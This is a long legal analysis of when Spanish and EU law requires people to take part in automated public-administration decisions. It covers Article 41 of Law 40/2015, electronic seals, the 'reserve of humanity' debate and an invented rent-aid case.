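# Human-in-the-loop requirements for automated decisions in public administration under Spanish and EU rules

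## How an administrative case is decided, and which laws bear on automating it

Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, a person must take part in a decision that software could otherwise make alone, or at least be able to control the software that makes it. Spanish public bodies already use programs to check applications, calculate payments, choose whom to inspect and draft decisions, and software built on language models can now perform several of these steps in a row. The rules on when a person must step in are spread across two Spanish administrative statutes of 2015, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, Spain's security rules for public-sector computer systems, and the right to good administration. Lawmakers and courts developed them for different purposes, and the rules require human involvement at different points in a case.

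One invented case serves as the example throughout. Ana rents a flat and asks her town council for rent aid. The income ceiling for the aid is 15,000 euros a year. Ana's tax record shows 14,200 euros, but a recent payslip suggests 15,600. The council also pays a supplement, which depends on an official's assessment of social need.

### From application to appeal

Law 39/2015, the statute on common administrative procedure, sets the basic steps for handling a case. It covers the central government, the regions, local councils and the bodies that depend on them, so a village and a ministry follow the same basic sequence. Only a law may add procedures to that sequence, and only with good reason, according to the government's unofficial English version, the Secretariat-General for Digital Administration's *Articles and provisions relating to e-government of the Laws 39/2015 and 40/2015* (2021).

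Ana opens the case by filing a signed application that identifies her and sets out the facts and her request. The registry issues a receipt, usually automatically. The council's online form may also check her details against databases held by the council and other administrations, and show her a completed version to correct. These automated steps take place before any official opens the case.

A case officer checks that the application is complete. If a document is missing, the officer must ask Ana for it and give her ten days. If she does not answer, the council issues a decision that treats the application as withdrawn.

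Once the application is complete, the officer gathers evidence from the tax record, the municipal register of residents and perhaps a social services report. Ana can add documents and arguments, which the authority must take into account when it drafts its proposal. Before drafting it, the officer holds a hearing, normally on paper, by showing Ana the file and giving her between ten and fifteen days to comment. The officer may skip the hearing if the decision will rest only on facts, arguments and evidence that Ana put forward.

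The officer then sends a proposed decision to the competent body, the office or authority that the law empowers to decide the case and that is responsible for the decision. In a town council this is typically the mayor, the governing board or a councillor acting under delegation. The competent body can accept the proposal or decide differently. Once it has decided, the council has ten days to send Ana a notification with the full text of the decision and the appeals open to her. She has one month to ask the same body to reconsider, or two months to go to the administrative court. In other parts of the administration, a higher body often hears the appeal.

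Lawyers use the term "preparatory acts" for the steps that move the case forward, such as the request for a missing document, the social services report and the proposal. Ana can normally challenge only the final decision, which settles the case, and must raise any complaints about earlier steps then. She can challenge a preparatory act directly only if it in effect decides the matter, stops the case from continuing, leaves her unable to defend herself, or causes her irreparable harm. Even a routine preparatory act can harm her, because if a request for documents goes to the wrong address, she can lose her aid just as she would if it were refused.

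Administrative powers also differ in how much freedom they leave the competent body. Under a rule-bound power, the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts, while a discretionary power lets the body choose among several lawful outcomes. A single case can involve both kinds of power. The administrative law professor Huergo Lora, in *Informe nacional de España*, points out that rule-bound decisions still produce disputes and lawsuits, but that the doubt usually lies in how to classify the facts, since each classification leads to a single answer. A discretionary decision still requires a choice even when the authority has more information. He gives the example of the Covid pandemic, when authorities with the same figures on contagion risk could reach different decisions because some put reducing infections above everything else and others gave more weight to personal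 freedom.

### Three kinds of software

The word "algorithm" covers programs that do very different things to a case. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes of system by what each makes possible or difficult for a public body. Three broader kinds are enough to work out where a person should be involved.

The oldest kind of automation applies fixed rules. A programmer translates the legal text into code, somebody enters the data, and the program returns the result. For rent aid, it would compare an income figure with 15,000 and report whether the applicant qualifies. It would not process a payslip unless a programmer had written a rule about payslips. Some of these programs work across several applications, opening screens, copying data and filling in forms as a clerk would. Cerrillo Martínez (2026) reports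 in *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* that Spanish administrations use such software "robots" to process licences for café terraces, for instance. These robots follow steps that somebody set in advance, though they can look like agents.

Fixed rules are easier to inspect than other forms of automation, but they can still cause harm. A coding error recurs every time the program runs. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits systems of Florida, Texas and California, where failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted the policy. They also describe a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months without a break. The rule is easy to understand, but it may still discriminate against women on maternity leave.

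Developers build a scoring or predictive model by applying mathematical methods to data on past cases, to find patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. The model produces a probability, a score or a ranking. Huergo Lora gives the example of a model that picks out which of thousands of homes are most likely to be illegal tourist lets, so that inspectors know where to go. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool rates the risk of child abuse or neglect in a family from 1 to 20. Experts can inspect the formula behind that tool. With more complex models, they can only test how the model behaves, so an official who receives the score has less to go on when deciding whether to trust it. A council could use such a model to flag rent-aid applications that look likely to contain an error. A flag would be a reason to look at Ana's file, but it would not establish what she earns.

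An agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as searching a register or sending a notice. To process Ana's application, an agent might query the tax database, compare the answer with the payslip, write to her for an explanation and draft a proposal, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. It may also use a rule program or a predictive model. The Estonian government's Bürokratt began as a chatbot with hand-written rules and is becoming more like an agent, as its developers are adding a language model that can fetch information from other public databases.

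A language model that only answers questions has less effect on a case than an agent does, because the person who asked still has to act. But a wrong answer can also do harm. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agent that made the same error could act on it, and several more steps might follow before anyone noticed. Rystrøm and colleagues found no evaluation that accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks, so a council that buys an agent has little independent evidence of how well it works.

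Whether a person takes the decision does not depend on how sophisticated the system is. Huergo Lora points out that a very simple program can decide alone and a sophisticated model can merely advise. In Spain, full automation has been limited to simple programs. The state centre for automated traffic complaints has processed more than twenty million speeding cases, according to Cerrillo Martínez. Huergo Lora writes that nobody "for now" uses systems that combine artificial intelligence in the strict sense with fully automatic decisions. AI agents may change this, because they can connect stages of a case that officials used to connect by hand.

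### Four places for a person

Huergo Lora considers it usual in Spain for an official to decide each case, with a program supplying a draft that the official chooses whether to validate. In his view, an official may have ChatGPT or Gemini write the text of a decision, provided that the official takes responsibility for it and the decision is based on the law and the facts. He regards a program used in this way as legally irrelevant. Article 70 of Law 39/2015 keeps drafts, notes and the contents of computer applications out of the administrative file, so the file may not show whether an official worked out the decision or accepted a program's draft with little review.

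A person can instead watch a running system and step in when something goes wrong, without deciding individual cases. This role matters most with agents. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that checking results afterwards is not enough for a system that acts over time, and that public bodies need the capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt it while it works. For example, checking an agent's output after it has sent Ana a notice is too late to stop the notice.

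Review on request involves a person only after the affected citizen objects. Royal Decree 203/2021, which develops the 2015 statutes, requires the central government, whenever it authorises an automated action, to state which appeals are available. Huergo Lora reads this as a hint that people should have some extra way to challenge automated decisions, but he adds that no such practice has become established. Review on request also depends on Ana knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to complain.

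Article 41 of Law 40/2015, the statute on how public bodies organise themselves and act, requires an administration to assign responsibility for an automated system as a whole. It must name in advance the bodies in charge of the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and the body against which people can bring a challenge. The officials in those bodies may never open an individual file, but they are responsible for problems that a caseworker cannot fix one application at a time, such as a wrong income ceiling in the code.

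People use "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. The council could apply the phrase to a scheme in which a caseworker signs every rent-aid decision, a supervisor follows an agent's work on a screen and can halt it, the software refuses applicants and an official reviews the refusals that people contest, or the head of housing approves the program once and answers for its results. Engineers sometimes reserve the phrase for a person who must act before each decision takes effect, and call a person who only watches a human "on the loop", but the looser usage is common. The first scheme is the only one in which somebody necessarily has Ana's file to hand before the decision goes out, and even then a hurried caseworker may sign without reading the payslip.

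### Which laws apply

The relevant laws deal with different aspects of human involvement. Under Law 40/2015, the main question is who is responsible for an automated action. The statute defines this as an action that an administration carries out within a procedure, entirely by electronic means and without the direct involvement of a public employee. Under the GDPR, the question is whether a person took part in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under the AI Act, it is whether people can oversee the system, especially in uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits.

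The National Security Scheme, the mandatory information-security rules in Royal Decree 311/2022, concerns who was authorised to act in the system and whether a record shows what they did. Good administration, a principle that Spanish courts draw from the Constitution and EU law, depends on whether the authority gave proper reasons for its decision.

A council can comply with one of these laws and breach another, for example by naming every responsible body under Law 40/2015 but sending Ana a refusal she cannot understand. The laws also differ in scope. A program that only compares an income with a ceiling will usually fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of an AI system requires it to infer its outputs from the data it receives. Law 40/2015 still applies if the program runs without human intervention, and the GDPR applies because the program processes Ana's personal data.

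The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they bind Ana's council directly, without a Spanish statute to implement them. But they don't in themselves give the council permission to automate its decisions. According to Huergo Lora, the AI Act does not authorise an administration to use the systems it regulates, so permission has to come from elsewhere in EU or national law.

Spain's regions may add rules of their own, but Article 149.1.18 of the Constitution reserves to the State the basic rules on public administrations and the common administrative procedure. The regional rules on automation vary a good deal. A 2023 decree-law in Extremadura allows the regional administration to adopt administrative acts using AI systems. A 2024 Balearic law forbids automated action in any activity that involves value judgments, and a 2025 law in Castilla-La Mancha requires human validation of AI decisions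 unless the act calls for no subjective assessment or legal interpretation.

Huergo Lora considers most such rules declaratory and expects that courts would almost never annul a decision for breaching one. That seems right for the regional laws that merely promise to promote automation, but it is less convincing for the Balearic text, which is an outright prohibition and gives a judge a definite rule to apply. Ana's position may therefore depend partly on where she lives and on whether the regional rule extends to town councils. The permission in Extremadura, for example, covers only the region's own administration.

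## Automated administrative action in Spanish law

Ana's council must comply with Article 41 of Law 40/2015 whatever her region has enacted, because the article is one of the basic rules the State sets for every public administration. Its first paragraph defines automated administrative action, and its second lists what an administration must settle before automating. Neither paragraph excludes any type of decision or requires a person to take part in individual cases. Huergo Lora reads the article as a general permission, because its text presupposes automation, sets formal conditions for it and does not require a new law each time an authority wants to automate something. Those conditions apply only to acts that meet the definition, so their scope depends largely on how lawyers read three short phrases.

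### The three phrases of the definition

Article 41 applies only if the administration carries out the act or action wholly by electronic means. "Electronic" covers practically any equipment that produces, stores or sends documents and data, but "wholly" is harder to interpret. In the statute, the word modifies "any act or action", so the better reading is to take each act separately. If Ana brings her payslip on paper and a clerk scans it, the scan is one act, and a refusal that the software issues three weeks later is another. If "wholly" described the entire procedure, the scan would take every later step outside Article 41, and a council could avoid the article by keeping one paper form.

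The act must also take place within an administrative procedure. Cerrillo Martínez excludes automated public services in transport or public safety for this reason, although administrations are free to automate them. A council chatbot that wrongly tells Ana she earns too much to apply would probably fall outside the definition too, because she has not yet filed an application. So would software that ranks homes for inspection before any case exists against their owners. Huergo Lora describes such tools as going unnoticed. They shape preliminary choices, and nobody can appeal separately against a decision to open a penalty case.

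The last phrase requires that no public employee has intervened directly. This requirement once troubled Spanish lawyers, since the classical theory of the administrative act presupposes an office-holder who forms a decision. Cerrillo Martínez considers that doubt largely overcome because a statute now provides for acts without such a person.

The programmer does not intervene directly in Ana's refusal, and neither does the technician who starts the nightly run. An official who reads the draft and signs it does. On the wording alone, a single click is enough to take the refusal outside Article 41, and Huergo Lora likewise treats a draft that a person validates as a human decision. The article contains no test of how long the official looked, or whether she opened the file. A council could add a signature box to its program, have somebody click through a hundred refusals before lunch, and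 owe none of the duties in the second paragraph. (The GDPR has a more demanding test, which a rubber stamp may fail.)

The wording is even harder to apply to bulk signatures. Campos Acuña (2021), in *Comentarios al Reglamento de actuación y funcionamiento del sector público*, describes a 2018 draft of what became Royal Decree 203/2021. Under that draft, authorities would have automated an action wherever software could process the criteria. Where software could only sort files by shared attributes, an official would have acted on a whole group at once, and individual handling would have been the last option. The final decree includes neither this order of preference nor the collective category, so a bulk signature must now be classified as either direct intervention or no direct intervention.

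The signature rules support treating bulk signing as intervention, because the official's own electronic signature appears on each decision. But she signed Ana's decision at the same instant as four hundred others and did nothing specific to it, so a judge could reasonably doubt that her intervention was "direct". A council that signs in bulk would be wise to name the responsible bodies anyway, since this takes little effort.

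An automated report can fall within the definition even if a person decides the case. Article 41 covers acts of any kind, and its 2007 predecessor expressly included preparatory acts and mere communications. Most of Cerrillo Martínez's examples are minor steps, such as issuing receipts, numbering the pages of electronic files and exchanging data between administrations. If software certifies Ana's income to the case officer and no employee helps to produce the certificate, it is an automated action, and the council must have designated bodies for it.

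The position changes if the same figure only appears on the officer's screen and she then includes it in her own proposal. Whether Article 41 applies can therefore depend on whether the council treats the output as a document in the procedure or as a working note, which is largely up to the council.

### What the council must settle first

The second paragraph of Article 41 lists functions without defining them. For the rent-aid program, they would mean roughly this:

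| Function | In the rent-aid program |
|---|---|
| Specifications | Deciding which rules and data the program applies, including what counts as income |
| Programming | Turning the specifications into working software |
| Maintenance | Changing the program when the 15,000-euro ceiling or the tax register's format changes |
| Supervision | Following the program in use and acting when it goes wrong |
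| Quality control | Testing results, for example against cases that officials have worked out by hand |
| Audit, where appropriate | Examining the system and its source code, the text that programmers write |
| Responsibility on appeal | Answering for the act when Ana challenges it |

One body may take on some or all of these functions. It must belong to the administration, so a contractor can write the code but cannot be the body responsible for programming. This matters because, according to Huergo Lora, administrations usually adapt mass-market AI products or commission systems from technology companies.

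Gamero Casado and Berning Prieto (2025), in *Evaluaciones de impacto y herramientas para su cumplimiento normativo*, call Article 41 ahead of its time. They link its supervision to the human oversight that the AI Act now requires, its quality control to testing before deployment, and its audit to evaluation afterwards. This is a generous interpretation of a short list, because the article sets no error rate, no frequency for audits and no qualifications for supervisors. A village council could comply by naming its mayor for every function, even if the mayor has never seen the program. The words "where appropriate" also leave the audit largely to the administration's judgement. Cerrillo Martínez observes that real supervision depends on the knowledge and resources of each body.

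### Signing without an official

Article 43 of Law 40/2015, as reproduced in Ministerio de Hacienda y Función Pública's *Administración electrónica* (2021), makes the personal electronic signature of the officeholder or employee the default when an administration acts electronically. Article 42 makes an exception for automated action, which can use an electronic seal or a secure verification code instead.

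A seal works like an institution's signature. It uses a digital certificate that contains the institution's name and tax number, and it allows anyone to check who issued a document and whether it has changed since. If the seal belongs to a particular body, the certificate may also identify that body's head. Each administration must publish a list of its seals. According to a notice in the official state gazette, BOE (2021), the undersecretary of the ministry or the head of the public body creates a seal in central government by a published resolution.

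A secure verification code is a string of characters on the document. Ana enters it in the council's electronic office, its official website for formal dealings, and compares the copy she finds there with her own. The code does not reliably show whether a person took part. CARM, the regional government of Murcia, notes that an administration can link the code to a body and to the person who signs, if there is one, so both human and automated acts may carry it.

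These methods prove that the act comes from the body named on it and that nobody has altered it, but not that the calculation behind it is correct. If the program uses last year's income ceiling by mistake, its refusals will still carry a valid seal.

### Authorisation in central government

For central government and its public bodies, Article 13 of Royal Decree 203/2021 also requires the head of the competent body to authorise the automation by a resolution published on the electronic office. The resolution must set out the available appeals, where to lodge them and the time limits, and must establish suitable measures to safeguard the rights, freedoms and legitimate interests of the people affected. The decree gives no examples of such measures. Review by an official on request would be an obvious choice, but the decree does not require it.

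Huergo Lora considers the arrangement weak. The authority need not publish its resolution in an official gazette, and search engines reach electronic offices less easily than gazettes. The decree also does not require the authority to disclose in the act itself that software issued it. In his view, matters of this importance should not be left to a regulation. Some authorities have voluntarily gone further. For example, Autoridad Portuaria de Barcelona's *Instrucción reguladora del uso del sistema de actuación administrativa automatizada* (2023) requires the port to tell recipients when an act is automated.

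The authorisation rule applies only at state level. For local councils, Article 13 refers to a provision in Royal Decree 128/2018, which governs the nationally qualified secretaries, auditors and treasurers who work in local government. That provision treats their posts as administrative bodies when they perform their reserved functions electronically. Ana's council therefore needs no Article 13 resolution, but it must still make the Article 41 designations, for instance in a mayoral decree or a bylaw. Article 41 does not cover companies that the council owns, because it applies only to action by a public administration and Law 40/2015 does not count them as public administrations.

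Article 11 of the same decree is less well known but may be more useful to Ana. It requires every electronic office to include an up-to-date list of automated actions, with a description of each one's design and operation, its accountability arrangements and the data used in its "configuration and learning". The text published by the Ministerio de Hacienda lists the provisions that bind only the state level, and Article 11 is not among them, so the duty also applies to town councils. Ana should therefore be able to find the rent-aid program listed on her council's site.

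### Resolutions in practice

For example, the General Treasury of the Social Security, which collects contributions, automated decisions under Article 68 of Law 39/2015 in a resolution published on 29 June 2024 (BOE, 2024). That article treats an incomplete application as withdrawn. The software signs the decisions with an electronic seal, and the resolution attributes them to the directors of specified offices so that people know whose act they are appealing against.

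The Treasury chose a step that suits a fixed-rule program, since the system mainly has to check whether something arrived before a deadline. But the decision still closes the case. An applicant who sent the right document through the wrong channel would receive a sealed decision that no official had read, and would have to appeal for a person to review it.

The merchant marine authority has automated a smaller task, the storage of information in ships' electronic crew lists, under a resolution in force from 15 August 2025 (BOE, 2025). It expects applicants to get immediate answers and clerical work to decrease. Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) find that administrations have used automated action mainly for simple tasks of this sort, with little legal weight. This fairly describes most uses by number, though the speeding complaints and some social security decisions carry more weight.

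### Tax, social security and labour inspection

Campos Acuña identifies the General Tax Law of 2003 as the first Spanish statute to cover administrative acts that no public employee took part in. Article 96 requires a tax authority that acts automatically to guarantee that people can identify the bodies responsible for programming and supervising the system, and the bodies that decide appeals. The authority must also approve its programs before using them. If a procedure provides for ending with an automated reply, Article 100 treats that reply as a decision, so a taxpayer can appeal against it like any other.

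Law 11/2007, on citizens' electronic access to public services, extended the idea to general administration. It defined automated action as the product of an "adequately programmed" information system that does not need a natural person to intervene in each case. It allowed automated decisions only in procedures that provided for them. These rules were not basic law and so did not bind the regions, but several regions copied them with variations, as Cerrillo and Velasco recount. Law 39/2015 repealed Law 11/2007 with effect from 2 October 2016, according to BOE's *Ley 11/2007, de 22 de junio, de acceso electrónico de los ciudadanos* (2007).

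By then Article 41 had taken over most of the content and extended it to every administration. It kept the list of functions almost word for word, as an older resolution of the Ministerio de Hacienda under the 2007 law shows. But the definition no longer refers to adequate programming, and a procedure no longer has to provide for automation in advance. Parliament thus allowed automation more widely while keeping the old safeguards.

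Article 130 of the General Social Security Law, which BOE (2023) links to Article 41, governs automated decisions in social security. It allows them for unemployment protection and most other benefits, as well as for registration, contributions and collection, but not for non-contributory pensions. The head of the managing body must first issue a resolution that specifies the procedures and names the responsible bodies. The Treasury issued such a resolution in 2024.

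Huergo Lora uses retirement pensions to illustrate the benefits of automation. They used to take months to process, and new pensioners had no income while they waited. A system called Alfa Premium now recognises the entitlement and calculates the amount automatically, which has ended this gap in income. Programming errors have produced some incorrect pensions, but pensioners have had them corrected on appeal, as they did when officials made the mistakes.

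Labour inspection goes furthest of the three, because the automated act accuses someone of an infringement. Royal Decree-law 2/2021 amended the statute on labour offences to allow infringement notices without an inspector's direct intervention. A notice opens a penalty case and proposes a fine, which a later decision imposes. Royal Decree 688/2021 then regulated the procedure. If the employer's defence relies on facts that are not in the notice, an inspector must take over the file and report on those facts. An inspector therefore becomes involved when the data that triggered the notice may no longer be enough, but only if the employer replies.

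### Machine learning and language models

All these systems apply rules that somebody wrote in advance, and the second paragraph of Article 41 fits them well. If a fixed-rule program wrongly refuses Ana rent aid, an auditor can read the source code, find the line with the wrong ceiling and have the programming body correct it. Reading the source code achieves much less with a language model, because the code contains no line about rent aid and the model's behaviour depends mostly on numerical values that its developer fitted to huge amounts of text. The developer may be a foreign company that replaces the model with a new version on its own schedule. A council can name a body for "programming", but that body may control little more than the instructions it gives the model.

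Even so, the text does not exclude such systems. Huergo Lora holds that Article 41 applies whatever kind of software produces the decision, and Cerrillo Martínez also uses the term "automated administrative action" for acts that an AI system adopts without a person. Article 11 of the 2021 decree supports this reading, because a duty to publish the data used in "learning" makes little sense if only fixed-rule programs qualify. The definition no longer includes the phrase "adequately programmed", which might have supported a narrower reading.

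The strongest objection is that a resolution on a website has too low a legal rank. Boix Palop, as summarised by Cerrillo Martínez, argues that algorithms function as regulations, so an authority should adopt and publish them as regulations. Huergo Lora replied that "algorithms are algorithms and regulations are regulations", since many programs merely assist officials or complement existing rules. Cerrillo Martínez doubts that a single answer fits every algorithm, and he seems right. A program that compares two numbers adds nothing to the law. When an authority uses a model to decide which payslips are credible, however, it is in effect applying a standard of proof that no legislator wrote.

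Others would prefer new rules to a broad reading of old ones. Tahiri (2025), in *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, proposes a separate category of algorithmic administrative action and wants the common procedure statute to include a specific right to an explanation. Cases like Ana's show the need for such rules most clearly. Huergo Lora expects automation to remain limited to rule-bound powers, where he thinks AI has little to add. But in Ana's case the income ceiling is rule-bound and the evidence of her income is still contradictory. A language model could read the payslip, compare it with the tax record and choose a figure, and Article 41 would permit that on the same terms as a program that does simple addition. It is also disputed whether Article 41 would permit software to exercise a discretionary power.

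The larger gap concerns systems that are almost fully automated. Huergo Lora asks whether the rules for automated decisions should also cover software that influences an official, since confirming a draft is much easier than writing a different one. He also notes that an official who departs from a high risk score may fear blame if the harm occurs. Article 41 addresses neither problem. If an agent sends Ana a letter on its own, that is an automated action, and designated bodies must be responsible for it. If the same agent gathers the evidence, resolves the contradiction and drafts the refusal for an official to sign, the refusal falls outside the article, although the agent has had far more influence on the outcome.

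### Acts without the required designation or authorisation

Article 41 specifies no consequence for a breach. Notin's *Necesidad de motivación e invalidez de los actos administrativos* (2021) notes that the general principles of administrative law still govern algorithm-based decisions even without special rules. Judges have rarely had to apply those principles to this defect. The Spanish disputes that Huergo Lora describes are mostly attempts to obtain source code, such as the BOSCO case on an electricity discount. The consequences of a breach therefore have to be determined under the general rules on invalidity in Law 39/2015.

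An act is void if the body that issued it plainly lacked competence over the subject or the territory, or if the authority disregarded the legal procedure altogether. Ana could argue that, without a designation, no competent body issued her refusal. This argument could succeed if the council cannot identify any office responsible for the program. It looks weak if the council has power over rent aid, heard Ana and followed the usual steps, because courts interpret the grounds for voidness narrowly.

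Other breaches make an act voidable. A defect of form does so only if it deprives the act of something indispensable to its purpose or leaves the person unable to defend herself. The council would argue that a missing designation is purely formal. Ana has a decent reply under Article 43, which makes personal signature the default. An administration that has not met the conditions for automated action has no basis for omitting that signature. On this argument, the refusal she received lacks the signature of an official who should have decided it.

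An automated act with a defect of this kind generally seems best treated as voidable, though the outcome depends on the facts. If the council named every body except the one responsible for audits, or a ministry published its authorisation a week late, a court would probably find a mere irregularity and uphold the act. It would also hesitate to annul the refusal of an applicant who plainly earns 20,000 euros, since the council would have to refuse him again. Ana has a stronger case for annulment, because an official might have weighed the payslip differently.

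Whether an act is void or voidable has large practical effects, because one missing resolution can affect every act that a program has issued. People can ask an authority to review a void act at any time. A voidable act becomes final unless somebody challenges it within the ordinary time limits, and the competent body can cure the defect by ratifying it. Ana has some protection if the council sent her the full text of the decision without telling her which body to appeal to, because the notification then takes effect only when she appeals or does something that shows she knows what the decision contains.

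## The argument for reserving some decisions to people

Article 41 of Law 40/2015 doesn't exclude any type of decision from automation, so some Spanish scholars look for a limit elsewhere in the law. They call it the reserve of humanity ("reserva de humanidad"), the doctrine that a person must make certain public decisions. Its main defender is Juli Ponce Solé, professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona. He drew on civil-service law, which already reserves some public powers to career officials. On his view, Ana's council could let a program check her income against the ceiling, but an official would have to decide on the supplement.

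### The argument step by step

The doctrine starts from good administration. Ponce Solé (2025), in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, rejects the traditional Spanish idea that discretion is a free choice among outcomes to which the law is indifferent. An authority with discretion has a duty of care. It must weigh every relevant factor, leave out the irrelevant ones and look for the best outcome for the general interest. The Supreme Court has linked good administration to this duty in many judgments, including one of 4 November 2021. From there the argument has four steps:

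1. Discretion requires the authority to weigh the particular case.
2. Weighing a case well takes capacities such as empathy and practical judgement.
3. Machines lack those capacities.
4. A person must therefore take discretionary decisions.

Ponce Solé would reserve only discretionary decisions to people, and he lets officials use AI as support when they make those decisions. He accepts the full automation of rule-bound powers. He also ties his conclusion to the present state of the technology, which is a weakness in his argument.

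### Does discretion always mean weighing the single case?

Suppose the council programmed its software to pay a supplement of 80 euros to every household with two children. Families with very different needs would get the same amount, and the council would no longer be using the discretion the law gave it. English-speaking lawyers call this fettering, and Ponce Solé finds the same objection in French and German law. He concludes that a fixed-rule program can never exercise discretion lawfully.

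But authorities have always written guidelines and scales to make discretionary decisions consistent. Huergo Lora, whose reading of Article 41 as a general permission puts him at odds with the doctrine, argues in *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas* (2024) that once somebody has made the value choice, for example to minimise contagion above all else, software can turn it into a mathematical function and calculate the results. The authority would then do its weighing once, for everybody. This would make decisions more consistent. At present, one official can apply a scale generously and another strictly, and a court that sees one file at a time may uphold both. Ponce Solé himself lists reducing this unwanted variation among the benefits of AI.

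He answers that a guideline leaves room for exceptions. He accepts software that produces a guideline if a person then adapts it to each case. This argument is persuasive for a family whose situation the scale's drafters did not foresee. It is less persuasive for the many ordinary cases in which the official would have applied the guideline anyway.

### Empathy and practical judgement

Ponce Solé argues that using discretion involves emotion and will as well as thought. He draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that good decisions need more than rationality. He also cites the European Ombudsman, who has described good administration as "being humane and human". He adds a form of practical reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain the facts. A caseworker does this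 when she sees Ana's two income figures and wonders whether the payslip includes a one-off payment.

Tahirí Moreno (2023) argues in *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* that nobody in Spain has a right to an empathetic decision, because officials have a legal duty to apply the law, while empathy is a matter of ethics. This seems right as far as it goes, since a judge could hardly annul a refusal because the official felt no empathy.

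A defender of the doctrine can still argue that empathy helps officials identify relevant facts. An official who cannot imagine living in a damp flat with a baby may overlook facts that the duty of care obliges her to weigh. But the legal test would then be whether the decision-maker identified those facts, and a system without feelings might identify them too. The argument from abduction is stronger, because an authority has to work out what contradictory evidence means before it can decide anything.

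The argument also depends on which human decision-maker the machine is compared with. Huergo Lora describes officials who favour an outcome because they like the applicant's lawyer, or for political or career reasons, and then give it a sound legal justification. He calls the human mind a black box, harder to decipher than any AI system. If he is even partly right, an argument that compares machines with an ideal caseworker would also count against real officials.

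### Skill and authority

The claim that machines lack these capacities is now the weakest part of the argument. Ponce Solé writes that AI cannot make abductive inferences, which was a fair description of fixed-rule programs and simple scoring models. But a current language model given Ana's file can suggest that the payslip includes overtime or an annual bonus, propose a letter to her employer, and give reasons for preferring one figure to the other. People can reasonably doubt whether it understands any of this, but it does weigh circumstances in the sense that matters for a file. A legal limit based on what machines cannot do will also shrink as they improve.

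The better reply is that a decision requires legal authority. A neighbour might assess Ana's needs more accurately than the council does, but the neighbour's decision would still have no legal force, because no law gave her the power to make it. Huergo Lora accepts a version of this. He writes that when a law gives a power to a body, people in that body must exercise it personally unless a rule provides otherwise. In his account, a text is a decision because the competent body chose that outcome over another, regardless of who or what drafted the words.

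The need for accountability also explains why discretionary powers should be reserved to people while rule-bound ones need not be, a distinction the empathy argument explains poorly. The legislature has already set the income ceiling, but it has left a choice open on the supplement, and someone whom citizens can hold to account has to make it.

EU law offers some support. The European Ombudsman reminded the Commission in 2024 that EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, but not wide discretion, and warned that using more powerful AI could amount to delegation. Similarly, recital 61 of the AI Act (an explanatory passage, not an operative rule) keeps final judicial decisions a human activity, however good the software is. No equivalent recital covers public administration. Ponce Solé thinks the same reasoning applies there, but the omission also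 supports the opposite reading, that EU legislators considered the point for judges and left officials out.

Basing the doctrine on authority creates a problem for its defenders, because it makes the reserve a default rule that legislators can change. Parliament can confer authority, so it could pass a statute that lets software award the supplement and makes a named body responsible for the decision. Ponce Solé concedes this in his own draft statute, which reserves value judgements to human officials unless a law provides otherwise and justifies the departure in terms of good administration.

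The head of housing, who approved the program, answers for its design, and someone might say that she therefore answers for its results too. But nobody chose the outcome in Ana's case, so anyone who believes that discretion means choosing in each case will find this insufficient.

Two further arguments for the doctrine rest on people's rights rather than on a machine's capacities. The first is the right to be heard, which Ponce Solé takes to include a human response to what the person says. The second is the right to reasons, which an opaque model may be unable to supply. Ponce Solé cites the French Constitutional Council, which held in 2018 that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without human control cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2022 about the screening of air passengers. Both rulings concern systems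 that change their own criteria, so they do not settle whether the same limit applies to a language model whose developer fixed its parameters before a public body uses it.

### Other places to draw the line

Huergo Lora starts from the view that using AI neither legalises an action nor makes it illegal. Article 41 does not distinguish discretionary decisions from others, and on his approach a judge would ask whether the decision complies with the rule that conferred the power. His practical conclusion is close to Ponce Solé's, because he also thinks that choosing between competing interests is necessarily human, though for "structural" rather than legal reasons. But if software awarded supplements sensibly, a judge following Ponce Solé would annul the awards because no person had decided them, while a judge following Huergo Lora would need to find some other defect, such as the absence of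 a rule authorising the automation.

Huergo Lora has the stronger argument on the text of Article 41 alone, since regional legislatures would have had little reason to add limits on discretion if the article already contained one. But Article 41 is part of an ordinary statute, and a court that treated good administration as a constitutional principle could read such a limit into it.

Others would decide which decisions to reserve by looking at the consequences of an error. Huergo Lora gives the example of a weather forecast with a ten per cent margin of error, which does not matter to somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The same margin may be acceptable in choosing which business to inspect, since the worst result is an inspection that finds nothing. It is unacceptable in a doubtful case where the output settles somebody's rights. A test based on risk also covers decisions that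 formally just apply a rule but can have ruinous effects, such as an eviction. Its drawback is that somebody must grade the risk beforehand, usually the authority that wants to automate the decision.

Tahirí Moreno proposes treating automated decisions differently depending on their result, under what he calls a presumption of fallibility. If a program approved nine hundred of a thousand grant applications, the approvals would take effect at once. The hundred refusals would only be preparatory acts, and the law would presume them wrong. The competent body would have to check each one against the application, then either correct it or, after hearing the applicant, confirm it with reasons in fact and law. He bases the distinction on the right to be heard before an adverse measure, in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and on the duty in Law 39/2015 to give reasons for acts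 that restrict rights.

Tahirí Moreno's main example is BOSCO, the program that checks applications for an electricity discount. The Civio foundation reported that it always refused widowed people on low incomes, even when they met the conditions. Under his proposal, an official would have reviewed those refusals before they took effect. The proposal covers only rule-bound powers because he already reserves discretionary decisions to people on a separate ground, that an authority cannot justify them with a probability.

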